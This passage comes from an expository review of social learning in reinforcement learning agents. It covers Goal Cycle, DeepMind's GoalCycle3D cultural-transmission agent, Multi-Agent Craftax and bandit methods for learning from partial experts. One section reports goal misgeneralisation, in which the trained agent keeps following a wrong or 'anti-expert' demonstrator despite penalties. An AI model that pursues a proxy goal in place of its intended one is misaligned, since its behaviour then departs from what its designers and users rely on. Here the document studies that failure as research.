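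Ndousse discusses the issue in a project post, *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020). If a behaviour appears after researchers give agents a reward or built-in bias that favours it, they have shown that their setup is *sufficient* to produce it. If it appears without such encouragement, they can make the stronger claim that it is a property of the situation, and expect it wherever capable agents face a similar one. Ndousse hoped for the second kind of result. The Goal Cycle result is closer to the first, though it also shows that the penalty and the loss were necessary in that world.

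The choice of grid world affects whether novices learn from experts. In an earlier grid from the same project, agents searched a cluttered space for a goal, with no order to discover, and novices learned no better beside experts than alone. The task was easy enough to solve without help, and novices were seldom close enough to an expert to learn by watching it. Ndousse designed Goal Cycle partly to bring novices and experts together, since even a novice soon learns to reach its first goal.

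The post also warns that an agent may score highly by following a very simple rule, such as "follow a blue agent". Nobody had built in a liking for blue agents. The novices followed experts to get the reward, which the experts knew how to find, much like Byrnes's example of going to the cabinet where someone else got an apple. But a biologist who saw only the trained agents might well conclude that they had an instinct to stay near successful companions, particularly after watching one do almost nothing on its own. The biologist could check by training the same kind of agent without the penalty, since an inborn attachment should still appear.

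### Related work from 2025 and 2026

The same loss did not help in the richer game that Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) describe in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*. However, agents have come to depend on others in quite different simulations.

Govoni and Romanczuk (2026), in *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, trained small networks to find a hidden patch in a square room. Up to five other agents shared the room, some walking straight to the patch and others wandering at random. The researchers then tested each network alone and again with one agent sitting on the patch, and used the difference in travel time to measure its dependence on others. The typical network became dependent once its training room held two agents that walked straight to the patch, and adding more did not increase its dependence.

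Some of these networks navigated by the walls and did not rely on other agents. Others were followers that hardly moved when alone, and those trained among both skilled and random walkers tended to wait until another agent reached the patch, much as the Goal Cycle novices waited for the expert. A third group travelled by landmarks for most of the way, and would have looked independent to an observer during that stretch, but needed to see another agent near the patch to finish. Govoni and Romanczuk used no auxiliary loss. They used an evolutionary method that selects whole networks by performance, and the score included the remaining distance, so even a failed run gave some guidance.

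Copying that the designer builds in can also create dependence. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026), simulated learners searched a grid for rewards beside an expert for ten episodes, then alone for ten more. Some had a built-in bias towards moves that brought them closer to the expert. Among these, learners that stored only the value of each move did worse after the expert left than similar learners that had never had an expert. Learners that also stored where each move led, and used this to plan, kept improving. The predictive loss in Goal Cycle also trains a network to predict how the world changes, but it did not prevent dependence, probably because the agents did not plan with their predictions. Another likely reason is that Keßler and colleagues' learners had to practise alone after the expert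 left, while the Goal Cycle agent did so only after the team changed its training.

Another way around the zero gradient is to attach a reward to the demonstration. In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026) stored a few demonstrations, each with a signal of whether it had ended well or badly. On top of its task reward, the learner gains reward when its behaviour resembles a demonstration that ended well and loses reward when it resembles one that ended badly. This helped agents survive longer in a simulated pavement world where death ends the episode without penalty. Because another agent's fate directly affects the reward, the method also gives learners something close to a built-in social drive, which Ndousse and colleagues had avoided.

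Researchers have begun to apply prediction and social learning to language-model agents. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes training a model on an expert's record to predict the computer's replies as well as the expert's commands. Unlike the Goal Cycle loss, this explicitly includes copying the expert as an objective. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language-model agents chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and those that could learn from others mostly did no better than those working alone. One reason was that social agents using one model, Qwen, completed a choice in only 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent for solo agents. Fixing this and encouraging more exploration still did not put social learners clearly ahead.

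The paper connects its results to a problem that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying benefits the individual who copies, but if everyone copies, nobody discovers anything worth copying. The Goal Cycle novices did not face this problem because the team had trained the experts beforehand and there were two experts for each novice. A grid with only novices would presumably have stayed at a return of 1, with each novice waiting for another to try the second goal.

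## GoalCycle3D: copying a human after one demonstration

The solo tests in Goal Cycle could not show whether an agent would remember a route it had just watched. In 2022, Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind reported an agent that could remember one, and they published the final paper in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They let an expert tour a set of goals beside the agent, then removed the expert partway through the episode. The agent continued the same tour alone. It could also do this after watching a replay of a person's movements, although it had trained only with scripted bots.

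### Coloured spheres in a hidden order

The team built a family of computer-generated worlds called GoalCycle3D. Each world is a square field between 16 and 37 metres wide, with bumpy ground and obstacles that a player has to walk round, jump over or crouch under. The field contains four or more coloured spheres. As in Goal Cycle, a player earns reward by visiting the spheres in a hidden order. The program draws new positions and a new order for every episode.

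A player earns +1 for whichever sphere it enters first and for each later sphere in the correct order. It earns −1 for a wrong sphere and must then continue as if that sphere were its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing. The reverse of the correct order is also correct, which was not the case in Goal Cycle.

A tour is a loop, so it makes no difference where the player starts, and n spheres allow (n − 1)! different orders. Two of these are correct. A player that picks an order at random at the start of an episode therefore gets a correct one with probability

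2 / (n − 1)!

A random order has a 1 in 3 chance of being correct with four spheres, 1 in 12 with five and 1 in 60 with six. With three spheres every order would be correct, so the task needs at least four. A player could also go round a smaller loop that leaves out a sphere, but this scores less. In a sample world with four spheres, a bot that toured all of them scored about 20 on average, and one that visited only three scored about 9.

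The agent perceives the world through simulated LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances by sending out rays. Each of its 196 rays returns the kind of object it hits, the distance and, for spheres, the colour. The agent also receives its latest reward as input, so in principle it can detect when it has entered a wrong sphere. The bot it trains with has access to the correct order of the spheres from the start. Unlike the Goal Cycle experts, this bot does not change colour when it succeeds, so the agent cannot judge the bot's skill by its appearance.

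### Measuring what the agent takes from the expert

To measure cultural transmission, the team compares the agent's scores in three versions of an episode. The expert stays throughout in one version, leaves halfway in another and never appears in the third. If E is the expert's own score, the CT metric is

CT = ½ × (full − solo) / E + ½ × (half − solo) / E

Here "full", "half" and "solo" are the agent's scores in the three versions. The table applies the formula to illustrative scores, assuming the expert scores 20.

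| Agent | Full | Half | Solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the expert | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the order without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A pure follower gets the full ½ from the first term. It earns nothing after the expert leaves, so the second term adds only ¼, for a total of 0.75. An agent that follows at 80 per cent of the expert's rate and continues at 60 per cent once alone also gets a CT of 0.75. The team acknowledges this ambiguity and tests memory separately. The last row shows that CT does not measure skill. An agent that solves the task perfectly by itself scores 0, as does one that ignores the expert and does badly.

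To rule out memorised routes, the team also computed CT on held-out tasks. The team conservatively counted about three million possible arrangements of five coloured spheres in a large empty field. Training used at most 50 of them, so the agent had almost certainly never seen the test arrangements. A team member who knew the correct order recorded the demonstrations for these tests. The recorded paths differ from a bot's because a person takes a few seconds to get going and does not repeat each lap exactly.

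### The training recipe

The team calls its method MEDAL-ADR, which stands for memory, expert, dropout, attention loss and automatic domain randomisation. The researchers tested the parts by ablation, training each reduced version ten times. They ran the ablations of every part except domain randomisation in a small field with five spheres and almost no obstacles.

The agent's memory is a 512-unit recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. Without it, the agent scored zero because it could not connect what it was seeing with anything it had seen before.

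Without the expert, the agent also scored zero. It learned to avoid the spheres, although the first one entered always gives a reward. The solitary agents in Goal Cycle touched one goal before they stopped.

Expert dropout hides the expert bot for part of the training. At each step, the bot switches between visible and hidden with a small probability, which at the initial setting gives about 20 switches in an 1,800-step episode. An agent that only follows the bot gets little reward while the bot is hidden, so it benefits from remembering the route. Agents trained with a bot that was always visible scored higher early on but ended with a lower CT and could not continue the tour alone. Borsa and colleagues, and later Ndousse and colleagues, had removed experts for whole episodes, but the DeepMind team believes it was the first to do so within an episode.

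The attention loss trains the network to keep track of the other player. The network uses its memory and current action to predict the other player's position relative to the agent, and training reduces the error. The true position comes from a separate sensor that the agent never receives as an input, so the agent doesn't need the sensor after training. When the other player is hidden, the loss is zero. The team gave the attention loss ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning objective, because a higher weight made the agent better at learning from the expert. Predicting the other player's present position worked better than predicting a past or future one. Without the loss, the agent scored zero even though an expert was touring the spheres in front of it.

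Automatic domain randomisation makes the training worlds harder as the agent improves. It controls seven settings: the size of the field, the density of two kinds of obstacle, the height and spacing of the bumps, the bot's speed, and how often the bot appears or disappears. Each setting starts within a narrow range. The program regularly tests the agent in worlds at the edge of a range and computes its average CT there. It widens the range if the average is above 0.85 and narrows it if the average is below 0.75. Agents that trained on the hardest worlds from the start hardly learned anything. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, agents that trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds reached only half the CT of agents trained with the full method.

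The full training run lasted more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour, so the agent took more than a billion steps to learn how to pick up a new route within one episode.

In the small field, removing any one of the memory, the expert or the attention loss eliminated cultural transmission. Bhoopchand and colleagues conclude that the set of ingredients is minimal. That is true of their world and learning algorithm, but ablation cannot show how much each ingredient contributes.

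### From following to independence

The team also trained agents without domain randomisation, in a small empty field with four spheres, and measured CT throughout. Training went through four phases.

At first the agent learned to move and explored, but its score barely rose. It then learned to follow the bot, and CT climbed to 0.75, the value for a pure follower. Next it began to remember the route while the bot was hidden, and CT approached 1. In the last phase it stopped needing the bot. It tried out the spheres, worked out the correct order from the rewards and penalties, and toured them. Its score kept rising while CT fell back towards 0.

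By the end, the agent was slightly better than its expert. The expert bot passes through the centre of each sphere because this was easy to program, whereas the agent learned that touching the edge is enough. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment in this way. The team describes copying as a bridge to a skill that the agent then uses alone.

The Goal Cycle agent instead went from skill to dependence, probably because experts were always present. In GoalCycle3D the bot kept disappearing, so the agent had reason to practise alone.

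CT is near 0 both before the agent has learned to follow and after it has become independent. A researcher who tested it only at the end would find that it solved the task equally well with and without an expert, and might conclude that nobody had taught it. But it would never have learned the skill without an expert. Similarly, the village child might help without an example by the time the researcher arrives, but have learned to do so from the adults.

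The team deliberately kept its best agent out of the independent phase. Copying is only worth learning while it earns more reward than working alone, so domain randomisation had to keep the worlds hard enough for the expert to remain useful. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes this choice as expedient, because the team wanted to study copying. As a result, the finished agent copies well but cannot solve the task if no expert ever appears.

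### Memory after the expert leaves

To test recall, the team ran episodes of ten consecutive 900-step stretches, with the expert touring the spheres only in the first. In the second stretch, the finished agent continued the tour successfully, but an agent trained with an always-visible expert could not. The finished agent kept performing well for several more stretches, although its training episodes had lasted only two. This held for both scripted bots and recorded human demonstrations. Repeating the same route may help the agent remember it.

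Bhoopchand and colleagues report in their supplement that CT reached 0.85 on held-out tasks with human recordings, four spheres and no obstacles. The agent had not trained with four spheres. It also remembered six-sphere tours whose path never crossed itself, but with six spheres and many crossings it could only follow the demonstrator. In fields that were both rougher and more cluttered than those in training, it also followed but forgot the route. The team suspects that larger fields require more memory because each lap takes longer to watch.

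The agent could also learn from an expert bot when the team added random noise to the bot's movements, although its training had included no noisy experts. It could identify and remember the correct route with up to 30 per cent noise, and could still follow the bot with 50 per cent. The noise and recall tests used the team's best agent, whereas the ablation results are averages over ten runs.

All the human demonstrations came from one member of the team, who already knew the correct order. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim the agent would learn equally well from people in general. Training also relies on a scripted expert, which isn't available for many tasks because someone has to be able to program the solution first. The team suggests replacing such bots with earlier generations of agents.

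### The two-action test

A higher score beside an expert does not prove that the agent learned from what the expert did, because company alone might make the agent bolder. To check this, the team used the two-action task, which Dawson and Foss introduced in a 1965 study of budgerigars. The experimenter chooses a task with two solutions, shows each half of the animals a different one, and records whether they prefer the solution they saw.

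In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions round the loop. The team ran pairs of episodes in which the expert bot toured the same spheres in opposite directions. Across 1,000 trials, every complete, correct lap the agent made went in the direction the expert had shown. This result excludes incomplete laps, so it does not measure how often the agent succeeded, but it is very strong evidence that the agent copied its direction from the expert.

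The test does not show whether the agent remembers a path through the field or the order of the colours, for instance red, green, blue, yellow. The team lists this as a limitation and suggests moving the spheres when the expert leaves, while keeping the colour order the same. An agent that had stored a path would then go to empty places, while one that had stored the colours would still succeed.

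It is also unclear whether the agent imitates in the strict sense of copying body movements. The team says that it does and must therefore solve the correspondence problem. But the reward depends only on which spheres the agent enters and when. An agent that moved between the spheres in its own way, which psychologists would call emulation, would get the same reward as one that reproduced the expert's turns and jumps. The supplement defines imitation more loosely, as copying the salient features of a demonstrator's behaviour, and the agent meets that definition.

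The test also could not show where the agent's ability to copy came from. The agent learned the direction from the expert during the episode, but it was already prepared to copy when the episode began.

### Copying a wrong demonstration

The team also ran an episode in which the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order and then left. The agent followed the bot and continued the wrong order alone, although it received a penalty each time it entered a wrong sphere. In another episode, the bot started in the correct order but switched to a wrong one halfway through, and the agent kept following it.

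*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a further experiment with the same agent. A partner was present throughout, but it was either a bot that moved at random or an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The paper stresses that the agent could have worked out its mistake from its own rewards, which it received as an input.

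This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts it with the failure caused by a faulty reward, where the agent behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on the reward that trained it because it is pursuing something else. The GoalCycle3D reward was correct, but the bot toured the spheres correctly throughout training, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "visit the spheres the other player visits" always led to the same actions. Training therefore gave the agent no reason to learn one rule rather than the other.

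Another cause may be the decision to keep the agent out of the independent phase, where agents had learned to use penalties to reject a wrong order. The finished agent had always had a reliable expert to copy in worlds too hard to solve alone, so it may never have learned that a penalty means the order is wrong. An agent from the independent phase might have resisted the wrong demonstration.

Bhoopchand and colleagues consider the result unsurprising and propose training with varied experts, including some that are noisy or have different aims. They expect agents trained this way to learn when to trust a demonstrator and when to explore for themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

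A researcher might try to distinguish a social instinct from copied behaviour by penalizing the village child for helping and seeing whether it continues. By the same test, the GoalCycle3D agent would seem to have an instinct to stay with its companion, since it kept following despite large losses, even though its reward contained nothing about other players. It persisted because its weights were frozen, so the losses could affect its behaviour only through its memory. A researcher who uses this test should therefore let the agent keep learning while it is penalized. Further training should teach an agent with no social reward to stop following bad guides, whereas an agent with a rewarded drive to stay close might continue.

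### The "social neuron"

The team also searched the trained agent's memory for signs of how it tracks others. They ran the agent for 200 episodes and recorded the 512 values in its memory and whether the expert was visible at every step. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the expert's presence from those values. The team called the memory units that the classifier weighted most heavily "social neurons". The activity of these units changes abruptly in size or sign when the expert disappears.

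To confirm that these social neurons carried the information, the researchers replaced their values with random ones in the classifier's test data, then randomized everything else instead. The classifier could reliably predict the expert's presence from the social neurons alone. In an agent trained without the attention loss, the classifier did poorly, and no unit stood out.

The evidence suggests that the social neuron registers whether the other player is present. This is a more modest description than Bhoopchand and colleagues give when they write that it "encapsulates the notion of agency". The experiment also doesn't show that the agent uses this unit to decide what to do, because the researchers altered the values they gave to the classifier, not the agent's memory while it was acting. The attention loss trains the memory to hold the other player's position, so it is unsurprising that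 the memory also registers that player's presence.

A biologist who examined the GoalCycle3D agent and found a unit that responds to the presence of another player might easily mistake it for one of the inborn detectors that Byrnes describes. The designers chose the objective that produced the unit, but they did not design the unit itself.

A second unit, the "goal neuron", is active while the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the agent earns a reward. Its response is weaker when the agent is alone and enters a wrong sphere. In a noisy episode with the expert present, penalties no longer weaken the response. This is consistent with the agent's failure to learn from its mistakes when it has a bad guide, but the evidence comes from individual episodes rather than a systematic comparison.

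### Whether reward alone was enough

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as a "cognitive gadget" in Heyes's sense. They argue that an agent can learn it from individual reward alone, as long as its world contains knowledgeable companions and it has a minimal set of biases.

They are right about the reward. The agent gets none for staying near the expert or matching its direction, so it copies because copying leads to more spheres. But the biases contribute a great deal. At every step when the other player is visible, the attention loss gives the network the exact error in its estimate of that player's position, and the agent scored zero without this loss. The team compares the loss to the inborn tendency of humans and many animals to attend to the movements of living things. However, the slight bias that Heyes allows newborns only directs their gaze, and they get no precise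 measure of the error in their estimate of their mother's position. The team thinks a simpler world or a stronger learning algorithm might make the loss unnecessary.

The training schedule also depended on social learning. Domain randomisation used the CT metric to choose the worlds, making them harder when the agent learned well from the expert and easier when it did not. The reward was individual, but the designers arranged the agent's experience so that copying would continue to bring reward. Human upbringing may be similar. The team cites the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help, and parents often choose such tasks. Still, a child who grew up without such help would be a better test of whether reward alone is enough.

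The comparison with childhood is also uncertain. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* compared the agent's training to a childhood, but the published version compares it to a combination of phylogeny and ontogeny, the evolution of a species and the development of an individual. If training corresponds to childhood, the agent learned to copy much as Heyes says children do. If it corresponds partly to evolution, the trained network that enters a test episode resembles a newborn that can already copy, and someone who thinks imitation is inborn could cite the result as support. The experiment does not show which reading is correct.

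The agent also did not learn in the way Heyes proposes for infants. The bot in GoalCycle3D never imitates the agent, which learns by trial and error that following the bot brings reward. The team says it does not regard the method as a direct model of how people come to copy. The experiment shows that a general learning algorithm can produce copying from individual reward, given strong training in tracking others and a suitable sequence of worlds. This makes it harder to argue that copying must be inborn because it is too difficult to learn.

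### Beyond GoalCycle3D

Bhoopchand and colleagues give a "qualified no" to the question of whether their recipe would work everywhere. It should suit other tasks that consist of a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking. But it assumes that the learner can see the expert and the goals, that a first reward is easy to find, that mistakes are reversible and that the correct order does not change during an episode. A task without those features might need different ingredients. When Ye and colleagues applied the CT metric to a richer open-world game in 2025, their agents scored close to 0.

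In later work, Keßler and colleagues simulated some learners that used an expert's behaviour to adjust their estimates of how valuable each state or action was. These learners reached the expert's level during training and remained stable after the expert had gone, even when they had no model of the environment to plan with. They stored the expert's influence in their own estimates from the start, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent needed expert dropout to keep what it had seen. However, they searched a far simpler grid, and their designers specified how they would use the expert.

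Other researchers have addressed the agent's tendency to trust anyone. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a model that decides at each step whether watching another player is worth the time. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. The model considers the goals the other player might have, weights each by how well it fits that player's movements so far, and simulates what it would learn by watching for a few more steps. It watches only if it expects that watching first and then fetching its own goal will take less time than going ahead alone.

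*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes experiments on the same choice. Participants control a red character and can learn which wizard holds an amulet by watching a blue character who already knows. A harder version has three treasure chests, so participants also have to work out which one the blue character wants. Another version adds a green character, and participants choose which of the two to watch at each step. The study also includes novices, who know no more than the participant, to test whether people pay less attention to someone with nothing to teach. The GoalCycle3D agent had only encountered competent experts, so it had no chance to learn to tell experts from novices.

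A demonstrator may also be useful to some learners and not to others. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* makes this point about agents with different aims, and proposes a method for finding and using the others' partial expertise. Because methods like this one and the theory-of-mind model have selectivity built in, they don't show whether an agent that learns from reward alone among good and bad experts would become selective by itself, as the DeepMind team expected.

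Language models can also reproduce bad examples. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model received a problem and a set of earlier attempts at it, without being told how well each had done. Without the attempts, 16.3 per cent of its answers matched one of them. With the attempts in view, 34.3 per cent did. The rate at which it reproduced the worst attempt rose from 0.7 to 3.1 per cent, and the rate for the best rose from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent. Seeing the attempts made the model more likely to repeat them, but it did not favour the good ones. Unlike the GoalCycle3D agent, the model had no penalties to indicate that an example was bad. The two also learned to copy in different ways. Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, while the GoalCycle3D agent learned to copy because the experts it had met were never wrong.

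## An open-world game in which watching experts did not help

The GoalCycle3D agent learned to copy in worlds that its designers kept adjusting so that copying would help. In 2025, Ye and colleagues used the auxiliary loss from Goal Cycle and the CT metric from GoalCycle3D in a more varied game, Multi-Agent Craftax, without such adjustments. Their learners did about equally well whether or not they could see an expert.

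### Twenty-two achievements

Multi-Agent Craftax is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Four players share a landscape of trees, stone, coal, iron, water and cows. They must eat, drink and sleep to survive, and zombies and skeletons attack them. The game has 22 achievements. A player can eat a cow at any time, but to make a stone pickaxe it must first gather wood, place a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine some stone. Each achievement earns one point, but only the first time in an episode. A player also gains or loses a tenth of a point for each point of health it gains or loses.

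Each player sees only the 7 by 9 grid of tiles around it. It also sees the position, health and belongings of any other player in view, so a learner near an expert can observe a good deal.

The team first trained the experts by reinforcement learning, each separately on its own reward. They then put a new agent in the same world and updated only that agent's weights. The new agent could see the experts for the whole episode, for the first 50 steps only, or never. Hidden experts stayed in the world and kept placing tables, which every learner could use, so the three conditions differed in what the learner saw but not in the tools available to it.

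Some learners also had the auxiliary loss, which trained the network to predict the other players' positions and belongings. These are the average numbers of achievements per episode after training:

| When the learner could see the experts | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 ± 1.28 | – |
| First 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| Whole episode | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |

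The experts themselves scored 15.84 ± 1.78. For learners without the auxiliary loss, the CT formula gives

CT = ½ × (14.44 − 15.44) / 15.84 + ½ × (14.68 − 15.44) / 15.84 ≈ −0.032 − 0.024 = −0.056

Ye and colleagues report an uncertainty of ± 0.083. With the loss, CT was −0.010 ± 0.080. Neither value differs clearly from zero. The caption of their results table swaps the two values, but the main text gives them correctly.

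### How much the experts had to teach

A learner that could never see an expert reached 97 per cent of the expert's score. If a learner had matched the expert perfectly in both of the other conditions, its CT would have been

1 − 15.44 / 15.84 ≈ 0.025

This is far below the 0.75 for a pure follower in GoalCycle3D, where an agent trained alone scored zero. It is also smaller than the measurement uncertainty, so the experiment could hardly have detected a learner that copied its expert perfectly. To be detected, a learner would have had to do much better than its expert.

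There was more to learn in the game. Ye and colleagues trained for 100 million steps, but they mention an earlier model that completed about 90 per cent of the achievements in the single-player version after a billion steps. An expert at that level, with close to 20 achievements, would have made a clear result possible.

The comparison also differs from the original CT metric, which measures what one trained agent picks up within an episode. Ye and colleagues instead compared agents trained under different conditions, which measures whether seeing experts led to a better policy. Because they compared scores after training, they could also have missed an early advantage that disappeared when the solitary learner caught up.

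### Borrowed tables and a reward for company

The team also trained four agents together from scratch, with no experts, and compared them with an agent that trained alone. The totals were similar, but agents in the group were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as collecting coal and placing a furnace.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools. When an agent used a crafting table, it had placed the table itself less than 10 per cent of the time, whereas a random choice among four players' tables would give 25 per cent. A second table uses up wood and earns no further reward, so it makes sense to use one that is already there. An agent can benefit from a table without having seen who built it, so this sharing need not mean that the agents were generous or had learned from each other.

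Changing the incentives did not help. The agents achieved less when they trained on a shared reward, possibly because each agent could no longer link its own actions to the rewards they earned. They also achieved less when they could attack each other, with a reward of +1 for attacking and −0.5 for being attacked.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to social learning was that the players tended to drift apart, leaving experts out of sight. The auxiliary loss seemed to work as intended. In one example, the network predicted that if it moved left, another player would appear further to the right. But the network can only learn from players in view, and there were few.

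To test this, the team gave agents a bonus for staying near each other, which acts as a simple built-in social drive. The agents learned to follow one another, but their achievements fell because agents that stay together explore less and compete for the same resources. The team seems to have tested the bonus on agents that were learning together, not on a novice with experts, so the test does not show whether staying close to an expert would have helped. It does show how an observer could be misled about the cause of following. Goal Cycle novices followed because the experts led them to reward, while these agents followed because the designers rewarded them for staying close.

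### What the expert has to know

Whether an expert is worth watching depends partly on what the learner can find out on its own. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* argues that, in the extreme case where an agent sees everything relevant and keeps a separate table entry for every state, reward cannot teach it to copy.

To see why, let x stand for everything in the world that affects the learner's reward, and e for everything about the expert, such as its position. The learner sees both. The argument assumes that the reward r depends only on x and on the learner's action a. It also needs the expert to leave x unchanged, an assumption that Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, write as

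P(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x, a) × P(e′ | e)

In other words, the world responds to the learner and the expert goes its own way. The learner then updates its estimate of the value of action a towards

r(x, a) + γ × Σ P(x′ | x, a) × P(e′ | e) × max Q(x′, e′, a′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose every entry in the table starts at zero. After one round of updates, each entry equals r(x, a), whatever the expert is doing. In the second round, the maximum on the right is therefore the same for every e′, so the probabilities P(e′ | e) add up to 1 and drop out. The same thing happens in every later round. The learner ends up with the same values, and the same best action, wherever the expert stands.

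An expert could even slow such a learner down. If the expert can stand on any of 100 tiles, the table needs 100 times as many entries, and the learner has to fill in each one separately.

The argument fails when part of x is hidden. Borsa and colleagues tested this in a grid with two rooms, where a goal lay in one of eight corners. A scripted teacher with access to the goal's location always walked straight there. The learner received no reward for following the teacher.

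When the learner could see the goal, having a teacher did not change how fast it learned or how well it finally performed. The learner used a neural network, which avoided the slowdown that a table would have caused. When the goal was hidden, the learner did no better with a teacher at first, but then it learned to use the teacher and improved markedly. A lone learner that toured the eight corners in a fixed order would have to visit four or five on average to find the goal. The teacher helped more in larger layouts, where searching takes longer and lone learners did not always finish.

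The learner also benefited from the teacher when it could see only the area around itself, including the goal once it was close enough. The trained learner looked for the teacher, went up to it and followed it to the goal, even in a nine-room layout it had never seen. Without the teacher, it waited in its starting room. Borsa and colleagues removed this dependence by hiding the teacher in a growing share of training, from a quarter up to all of it.

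The teacher did not always need to know more than the learner. In another task, one fruit was good and one was bad, but they looked identical to both agents. The teacher picked one at random, then changed colour to show whether it had been good. A learner with memory learned to wait, watch the colour and choose accordingly. The teacher helped by taking the risk and making the result visible, much like the Goal Cycle experts when they tried the goals in front of a novice.

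In Multi-Agent Craftax, the learners use a network, see only part of the map and share a world that the experts can change, so the argument about tabular learners does not rule out social learning. But the experts had the same kind of limited view as the learners. They knew more about how to play, for instance that a pickaxe requires a crafting table, but these rules are the same in every episode, so a learner can discover them by practice and store them in its weights. In GoalCycle3D, by contrast, the bot knew an order that changed every episode, so earlier practice could not supply it. This difference probably explains much of the null result, though Ye and colleagues did not test it. An expert might still know where the coal is on a particular map, but the learner would have to stay close enough to find out.

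People can gain from watching others even when nothing is hidden. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did better when they could see others' actions, even though all the information about payoffs was public. One likely reason is that people do not make full use of the information they have, and someone else's choice can show them what they missed. The table argument leaves this out because it assumes a learner with enough experience to get every value right.

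### Learning from partial experts

In the experiments so far, the designers supplied, or tried to supply, an expert better than the learner. But in most groups, people are good at some things and bad at others, and they sometimes have different aims. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* studies this in bandit problems, which are repeated choices with unknown payoffs. The learner sees which options the others choose but not the payoffs they receive.

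Its method judges the others by the learner's own experience. From its results so far, the learner works out the probability p(a) that each option a is the best. It also estimates how often each other agent i chooses each option, q(a). It then gives the agent a score:

Z = Σ p(a) × q(a)^(1/c)

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the learner gives to its own experience. An agent scores high if it consistently chooses options that look good to the learner. The learner scores itself in the same way, with p in place of q, and follows whichever agent scores highest.

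Suppose there are three options, the learner's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 0.5. Ann chooses the options with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and Ben with frequencies 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Ann scores about 0.39, the learner 0.24 and Ben 0.07, so the learner follows Ann. It combines her frequencies with its own probabilities and chooses the first option about 99 per cent of the time. If the learner knew nothing and gave each option a probability of one third, Ann and Ben would score the same. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot recognise even a perfect expert until the learner has some experience of its own.

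The tests mostly used ten options and 2,000 rounds. When the only other agent chose at random or always chose the worst option, the learner soon relied on itself. An older method that was optimistic about others did badly with these agents, but with a perfect expert it beat the new method at its default settings. In another test, three other learners each had a different set of three options, and only one set contained the best option. The new method still gained from watching them in the first 200 rounds, but two older methods did not, because they assumed that everyone was learning the same task.

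Fellow learners helped even when they learned no better than the learner watching them, because each had tried options and seen results that the learner had not. Agents in a richer world might benefit from peers as well as experts for the same reason. But the method has been tested only on problems where the state does not change, and with one social learner at a time. The learner also never has to leave its own work to watch, whereas watching in Multi-Agent Craftax takes time and resources.

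Ye and colleagues expected copying to help partly because strategies that copied a lot did best in a 2010 computer tournament run by Rendell and colleagues. As the bandit paper points out, copiers in that tournament received a noisy report of what the observed behaviour had earned. The Craftax learners could see other players' health and belongings, but not their rewards.

### Interpreting the null result

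Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods are poor at social learning and that the field needs better algorithms. They may be right. Keßler and colleagues found that learners with simple built-in rules for using an expert could apply what they learned to new reward locations and starting points, so a different learner might have done better in Craftax too. But Keßler and colleagues used a much simpler grid, and we can't tell from the Craftax experiment whether the learner was weak or the expert had little to offer.

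Borsa and colleagues also report a case in which the learner's earlier training mattered. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a small room where only its teacher, a rolling ball, could see the goal. They then moved the robot to a two-room enclosure with a new teacher and made the goal visible to both. The robot tended to stay near the teacher and began reaching the goal much earlier in training than a robot without a teacher, although the two ended up equally good. It had learned to follow in the first room, where it had to, and this habit helped it explore the enclosure, whereas the Craftax learners had no such preparation.

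Before training agents to learn from an expert, a researcher could check whether the world gives them anything to copy. One way is to write a simple program that follows the expert and uses what it finds, then compare its score with that of an agent trained alone. If the program does no better, the world is a poor place to test for copying, even if it offers many things to do. Recording how often the learner has the expert in view would also help.

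The same check matters in the village. Suppose the researcher raises one child where it can see the helpful adults and another where the adults are hidden, and both become equally helpful. That result alone would not show that the care drive made them helpful. Each child might have discovered on its own that helping brings rewards, or the first child might have spent its days on the far side of the village, where it could not see the adults either.

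## Skills that improve over generations of reinforcement learning agents

In Goal Cycle, GoalCycle3D and Craftax, agents learned from experts but did not go on to teach other agents. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of agents, each learning alongside the one before. The first generation had no knowledgeable agents to watch.

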